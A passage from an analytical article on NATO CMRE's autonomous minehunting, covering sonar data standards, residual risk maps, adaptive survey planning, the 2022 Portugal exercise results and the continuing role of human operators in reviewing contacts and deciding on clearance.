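Navies could build a more varied collection by pooling their surveys, but different sonars record data in different ways. CMRE is developing a standard NATO format for exchanging sonar data. In December 2023 the engineering association IEEE approved a project for a civil standard for SAS data. It covers raw recordings, finished images and accompanying information, including data from other sensors. Raw recordings are particularly useful for training, because researchers can process them all with the same software and remove some of the differences that a network might otherwise learn. Even with a common format, navies would still need to agree on what counts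 as a target and be willing to share images of their minefields.

### Sand ripples and residual risk maps

Some seabed will remain difficult however much data CMRE collects. A common example is rippled sand, which waves and currents shape into parallel ridges. When sound arrives across the ridges, each one casts a shadow into the trough behind it. A mine in a trough may receive little sound, and its shadow merges with those of the ridges, so the image may show no clear highlight and shadow for the detector or the network to find.

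CMRE's residual risk maps estimate, for each small square of seabed, the probability that the software would have missed a mine there. The estimate depends on the distance from the sonar, how well successive pings match, and image texture, which differs between types of seabed. Researchers need earlier data to fit the model that produces these estimates. The software also calculates how uncertain each estimate is, and the map that Dugelay and colleagues show adds this uncertainty to the risk, so poorly understood areas look worse. Ripples in the seabed appear on that map as veins of high risk. Pailhas and colleagues tested the calculation on board MUSCLE in 2022.

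The maps also depend on scarce data. In *Coverage Path Planning with Track Spacing Adaptation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Yordanova and Gips (2020) mapped an area off Tellaro, Italy, in 5 m squares. The map showed a fairly high risk even though the seabed was uniform and easy to search, which they attributed to a "suboptimally trained model". Errors in the map can waste time on extra passes or, if the risk is understated, lead to a ship passing over a mine.

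A risk map gives the chance that the search missed a mine if one was there, but a ship's captain might want to know the chance that a mine remains. Midtgaard, Warakagoda and colleagues calculate this for each square in *Multi-phase performance evaluation for modern minehunting systems*. If one square in 1,000 held a mine and the search missed 20% of them, a square in which the software found nothing would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of holding one.

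### Changing course during the survey

A vehicle that computes its own risk map can respond to it while still in the water. Dugelay and colleagues simulated this with data from a 2018 exercise. The vehicle started on parallel tracks that suited the shape of the area, updated the map after each one, and changed its heading when it found ripples, in order to send sound along the troughs, where fewer ridges block it. They describe the new path as following the ridges, but a vehicle with a side-looking sonar would then send sound across them, so the description fits the sonar's line of sight better than the vehicle's track.

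Yordanova and Gips tested a different adjustment at sea in September 2019. MUSCLE's blind strip extends 40 m to each side of the vehicle, so a neighbouring track has to cover it. The two tracks must be at least 80 m apart to keep their blind strips from overlapping. At that spacing, the far edge of the first strip is 120 m from the neighbouring track, so the sonar's useful range must be at least 120 m.

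Detection was most likely at around 70 m and became less likely towards both ends of the range. After each pair of tracks, the vehicle re-estimated its useful range and calculated the fewest tracks that would cover the remaining area. It then spaced them as closely as that number allowed, so that tracks overlapped where the images were worst. When operators overestimated the range, the method reduced the gaps in coverage. In another test, it improved data quality by 4.2% in nearly 30% of the worst data. The threshold for useful data was a detection probability of only 5%, which Yordanova and Gips call arbitrary.

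### When a second pass helps

Where passes overlap, Yordanova and Gips multiply each pass's probability of missing a mine. If each pass misses 20% of mines, two passes together miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). This is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mine missed on the first pass is no more likely than any other to be missed on the second.

Suppose instead that 10% of the mines are of a type that the network never recognises, and that it misses one in nine of the rest. A single pass still misses 20%, made up of the 10% it cannot recognise and one-ninth of the other 90%. The second pass finds most of the ordinary mines that the first one missed, but none of the unfamiliar type:

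0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

Two passes miss 11% of the mines, almost three times the 4% predicted by multiplying the miss rates of the individual passes, and additional passes cannot reduce the figure below 10%.

If ripples caused the first miss, a second pass from a new direction is less likely to repeat it, because the shadows fall differently. Changing direction helps much less if the mine is buried or its shape was missing from the training data. In those cases, another kind of sonar, or a network trained on different examples, is likely to help more than another pass with the same equipment.

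## Performance at sea and the role of human operators

In September 2022 CMRE took MUSCLE and BIONDo to the Atlantic coast of Portugal to run a minehunt with robots, from the first survey to identification. CMRE did this during two consecutive exercises between Sines and Sesimbra. The first, REP(MUS) (Robotic Experimentation and Prototyping using Maritime Uncrewed Systems), is a trial of new equipment that the Portuguese Navy organises with NATO and the University of Porto. The second, Dynamic Messenger, followed on 19 September. *Dynamic Messenger 2022* (LePage, 2023) describes it as NATO's first exercise for unmanned systems.

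### What ran on board

Before each survey, software planned MUSCLE's tracks using a curve that gives the chance of detecting and classifying a mine at each distance from the vehicle. Older planning tools apply such a curve to a single cross-section of a channel and assume the rest of the channel is the same. CMRE's planner works on a two-dimensional grid, so it can use what earlier surveys found in each part of the area. It makes random changes to the tracks and keeps every change that improves the plan. It also sometimes accepts a change that makes the plan worse, to avoid getting stuck on one that small changes can't improve. The user chooses what counts as an improvement, such as a lower average chance of missing a mine or more even coverage.

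During the survey, MUSCLE formed its images, mapped the seabed type and residual risk, and ran the networks that also estimate image quality and target type. Pailhas and colleagues say these networks ran in real time but outside the main chain of detection and classification.

Pailhas and colleagues report that the single-step design, which scores the whole image at once, ran only offline because its eight networks were too much for the graphics processor. LePage's slides list it as running on board in real time. The Pailhas account is more convincing because it is later and explains why the design did not run on board.

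### How many targets the software found

The single-step design gave 56% of the targets a score above 0.5. The older detector found 28%.

This is a large improvement, and the comparison may understate it. The 28% appears to be the share of targets that the detector passed on, before a classifier rejected any, so a complete system built on that detector could report at most 28% of the targets. Williams's tiny networks had matched a human expert on the chips they received, but in Portugal the detector produced no chips for most of the targets.

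The single-step design also lets an operator recover a low-scoring target by lowering the threshold, since a target scored at 0.4, for example, is still in the map of scores. Lowering the threshold cannot recover a target that the older detector has missed.

Pailhas and colleagues do not give the number of targets or say how many false alarms either method produced across the exercises. If there were only 25 targets, the two percentages would stand for 14 and 7. A method can find more targets by reporting more objects of every kind, so without those counts it is hard to say how much better the new design is. Even at its best, the new design left 44% of the targets below the threshold, far too many for a navy that wants to declare a channel safe.

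The image-quality estimate had a smaller but useful effect. Discarding contacts from poor images cut false alarms by about 20%, which would save BIONDo about ten trips if it had 50 false alarms to visit, but it also slightly lowered the share of targets classified correctly. Whether this is worth it depends on how many more mines would be missed, and Pailhas and colleagues give no figure. A navy could also send MUSCLE back over the areas with poor images instead of dropping the contacts.

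The networks recognised the shape of 64% of the Mantas, which are truncated cones, and 48% of the Rockans, which are Swedish mines shaped like low wedges. Random guessing among the four available types would be right 25% of the time, so the networks had learned something about shape. Pailhas and colleagues say the shape output is accurate when image quality is high.

These percentages cover only the mine shapes that reached the classifier. If 28% of the Mantas had reached it, the same share as for targets overall, the system would have found and correctly labelled 18% of all the Mantas (0.28 × 0.64).

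*Robotics at CMRE* (Faggiani and Ferri, 2024) describes the minehunting work as focused on water 10 to 100 m deep and on objects lying on the seabed. The results therefore also provide little evidence about performance on buried mines or in very shallow water.

### How a contact passed to BIONDo

MUSCLE may detect the same object several times, and navigation drift puts each detection in a slightly different place. A person or software must work out which detections belong together before a second vehicle sets off. Dugelay and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2019. In their example, the recognition software produces 13 detections, 11 of which are of real targets. The method merges the 13 into six contacts, which correspond to four targets and two false alarms. It also estimates the uncertainty of each position, which the second vehicle can use to set its search area.

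In Portugal, MUSCLE reported possible targets to the control system at the surface, and BIONDo received its tasks in a format called the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer (CATL). LePage calls this handover "machine to machine tasking", meaning that software passed on the order. CATL, a draft NATO standard, defines types of task, such as identifying or clearing a mine, and a short common language for assigning them and reporting progress. A central planner can assign a task to a particular vehicle, or the vehicles can pick up unassigned tasks themselves.

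The messages have to be short because sound carries little data underwater, so a submerged vehicle can report a contact far more easily than it can send an operator the image. A 5 m by 5 m image chip at MUSCLE's resolution has about 118,000 pixels. Uncompressed, at one byte per pixel, it would take nearly 16 minutes to send at 1,000 bits a second, a plausible speed for an acoustic modem. A 50-byte message with a position and a few scores would take less than half a second.

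CMRE's *2020 Annual Report* (2021) describes early work on a priority score for deciding the order in which to visit contacts when there are many. The score combines the probability that a contact is a mine, the travel needed to reach it, and whether it lies in a more important part of the area, such as a planned shipping route.

The exercises showed that this handover can work at sea, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it works, because neither Pailhas and colleagues nor LePage reports how many contacts BIONDo visited, how many it found again, or how many it identified correctly.

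The same network also linked CMRE with other participants, for a total of 30 systems from 11 institutions. A German research centre published a mine-like contact that appeared on the shared map. LePage reports in the slides, without giving a reason, that no targets arrived through the network from the Italian Navy's test centre, although the Italian vehicles could survey and report contacts.

### Identification with forward-looking sonar

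When BIONDo reaches the reported position, it first has to find the object again. Its sonar points about 20 degrees downwards and has a vertical beam of 15 degrees. From 2 m above a flat seabed, it therefore covers a patch from about 4 m to about 9 m ahead of the vehicle. The patch is only 2 to 5 m wide. BIONDo also can't control its sideways movement independently, so it has to turn or make another approach to keep an object in view.

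Automatic recognition is much harder with a low-cost forward-looking sonar than with side-scan or synthetic aperture sonar, as Ferreira, Djapic and colleagues noted in research done partly at CMRE. An object's appearance changes as the vehicle approaches, and a single image may show little more than a bright patch.

Palomeras Rovira, Furfaro and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Target Recognition for Mine Countermeasure Missions using Forward Looking Sonar data*, combine many images. One convolutional network detects objects in each image, and a second classifies them as mine-like or not. A map then divides the seabed into small cells and stores the probability that each cell contains a target. Detections close together raise this probability, and it falls if later images do not repeat a detection.

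An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a cell starts with a 10% chance of containing a mine, and the networks report a mine in 80% of images when one is there and in 20% when none is. The starting odds are 1 to 9. Each report multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each image without a report divides them by 4:

- one report: 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%
- three reports: 64 to 9, or 88%
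- one report, then two images without one: 1 to 36, or 3%

Additional images, like repeated survey passes, help less if they share an error, such as a misleading shadow seen from one side. In the method of Palomeras Rovira and colleagues, the vehicle automatically makes extra manoeuvres to map a detected object and can then return to its search pattern.

The researchers tested the system in simulation and on data from earlier mine countermeasures exercises. Recorded data can show whether the networks recognise objects in real sonar images, but it cannot properly test the manoeuvres because the vehicle's path is already fixed. The system looks for "mine-like" objects, so it automates the second search and improves the classification, but it does not automate the final identification.

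In autumn 2020, CMRE collected acoustic-camera images for identification during NATO's Dynamic Mariner exercise off southern France. On the same ship, a US Navy team's MK18 vehicle, fitted with a forward-looking sonar, went from detection to identification on its own. This was the first time a vehicle of that type had done so.

In 2025, CMRE's mine programme included what it calls a "sensor-agnostic" framework for identification, intended to work with any sensor. This would be useful because no sensor suits every case. A camera gives the most convincing picture in clear water but is of little use in mud, where sonar still works. Drifting mines may be easiest to see from the air, and CMRE took an aerial drone to the 2025 exercises in Portugal to detect, identify and track them. The difficult part will probably be putting the sensors on a common scale, because a score of 0.8 from a camera network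 can mean a very different chance of a mine from the same score from a sonar network. CMRE has described the framework's aim but not yet its performance.

### What people do at each stage

Human work begins long before a mission, when people label the training data. For a project with the French defence procurement agency, CMRE had some of the images from a 2014 exercise segmented by hand, meaning that a person marked out and labelled the regions in each image. The project used these images to measure performance on different kinds of seabed, so labelling errors would affect the results.

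Someone also has to set the score threshold. Pailhas and colleagues used 0.5 for the single-step design, and Dugelay and colleagues warn that a threshold can cause the system to disregard a target it had detected. The right value depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a navy considers a missed mine 50 times as bad as a wasted visit, it should visit every contact with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being a mine, or about 2%. A threshold of 50% would make sense only if the two mistakes were equally bad. The networks' scores are not true probabilities, so the navy would first have to check how often contacts with a given score turn out to be targets. Software can do the arithmetic, but a commander has to judge how much worse a missed mine is than a wasted visit, and the answer may differ between a warship in a hurry and a ferry route in peacetime.

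People review the contacts after a mission. At Dynamic Mariner in 2020, operators analysed the data from each mission, and the CMRE team sent NATO's maritime commander daily reports comparing the new robots with the older minehunting systems in the exercise. By 2022 CMRE was demonstrating software that automatically wrote readable mission reports, including the contacts and estimates of search performance. This saves time, but the recipient still has to judge whether the report is reliable.

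At Belgium's request, CMRE analysed how three medium-sized underwater vehicles performed in the 2020 exercise Sandy Coast. It reconstructed the missions and calculated each vehicle's false alarm rate, coverage rate and probability of detection and classification. The Belgian Navy wanted the results for a minehunting force that it was buying with the Netherlands.

Navies still rely heavily on people at this stage. At the 2025 exercises in Portugal, a French diving officer told Gosselin-Malo that human operators classify most sonar data on shore after taking it off the vehicle. SeeByte's *ATR System* describes the company's recognition software, supplied to six navies including those of the United States and Britain, as an "assist tool" for analysis after a mission. Some companies are moving the review earlier. In November 2026 the American firm Bedrock announced that its underwater vehicles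 now run recognition software on board, with people reviewing the results in real time, according to Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026).

Navies are also changing how they confirm that an object is a mine. In exercises in 2025, the French Navy surveyed the seabed with an underwater vehicle, evaluated the data ashore, and sent divers or remotely operated vehicles to confirm the possible mines. Some of the German Navy's small Quadroin vehicles searched the seabed while others went straight to the targets and filmed them. An operator can check the video without sending a diver down. The commander of the Portuguese Navy's divers told Gosselin-Malo that this was the first year they had detected mines, identified them and filmed each one in a single mission.

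The last decision is whether to neutralise the mine. CMRE's own chain stops before this point, but CATL includes mine clearance among its tasks, so a future system could send the order to neutralise a mine in the same way as a request for a closer look. Pailhas and colleagues do not say who would have to approve it. Navies already have the equipment. *France, UK embrace fully drone-based naval mine hunting with new tech* (Ruitenberg, 2024) describes French and British systems with uncrewed boats to find mines, underwater drones to disable them, and a portable operations centre. Faggiani and Ferri list liability among the matters still to be defined for unmanned vessels, and it would become pressing if a robot destroyed a pipeline fitting that its software had mistaken for a mine.

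### Out of the minefield or out of the mission

In 2019 Dugelay and colleagues at CMRE wrote that autonomy is how operators can be "displaced or altogether removed" from a mine countermeasures mission. In its account of its work in 2025, CMRE described the aim as removing the operator from the minefield, which is much easier to defend. An analyst on a ship several kilometres away, or in an office ashore, is in no danger from the mines, so safety doesn't justify removing people from the mission altogether. AFCEA's *Autonomous Systems May Take Man Out of Minefields for U.S. Navy* (2026) reports that the US Navy is also interested in taking people out of the minefield.

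The better argument for removing people from the mission itself starts from Faggiani and Ferri's claim that a reliable link between the command centre and underwater robots is impossible. A robot that needs approval for every step may spend much of its mission waiting, and one that loses contact has to be able to carry on. This is a good reason to let MUSCLE change its tracks or send BIONDo for a closer look without asking, since a mistake there usually just wastes some battery power. It is a much weaker reason to let software declare an area clear, because that decision can wait until the vehicle surfaces and a mistake could sink a ship.

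The 2025 exercises also suggest that using more robots does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed. Commander Andreas Montag, who heads unmanned systems in a German minesweeping squadron, told Gosselin-Malo that command and control had become "much more complicated" and needed more coordination and more people. Some problems were mundane. A British vehicle overheated, so its crew wrapped it in blankets to keep it cool and launched it earlier in the day. Two German surface drones collided, and a Portuguese fishing boat hit a French underwater vehicle and put it out of the demonstration. An exercise with over 200 unmanned systems is unusually crowded, and better software may reduce the coordination work, but navies will need people who can deal with such problems for some time.

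In a September 2026 article, *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force*, Vianello and Giorguli, a retired admiral and a retired master chief petty officer of the Italian Navy, argue that removing mines is not enough to reopen a sea route, because shipowners and insurers must also believe that it is safe. In the recent Hormuz crisis, they write, the mere possibility of mines could raise insurance premiums and keep ships away. They list highly trained personnel among the resources needed to counter mines, along with advanced sonar and autonomous vehicles.

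This argument supports keeping a capable force but doesn't settle which tasks people should do within it. An insurer might come to trust software with a long record of measured performance more than a tired analyst, but the published record from Portugal would not yet reassure many insurers. CMRE has proposed work on validating AI systems to build users' trust. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) says that the centre's sea trials let military operators try new systems early and develop tactics for them.

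If the remaining operators see only the software's list of contacts, they can reject false alarms but cannot recover the mines it missed. In Portugal, the older detector missed 72% of the targets. Operators can catch missed mines only if they also examine some of the original sonar images, including those in which the software found nothing. Checking a random sample would take far less time than checking every image and would let the navy estimate how much the software was missing.
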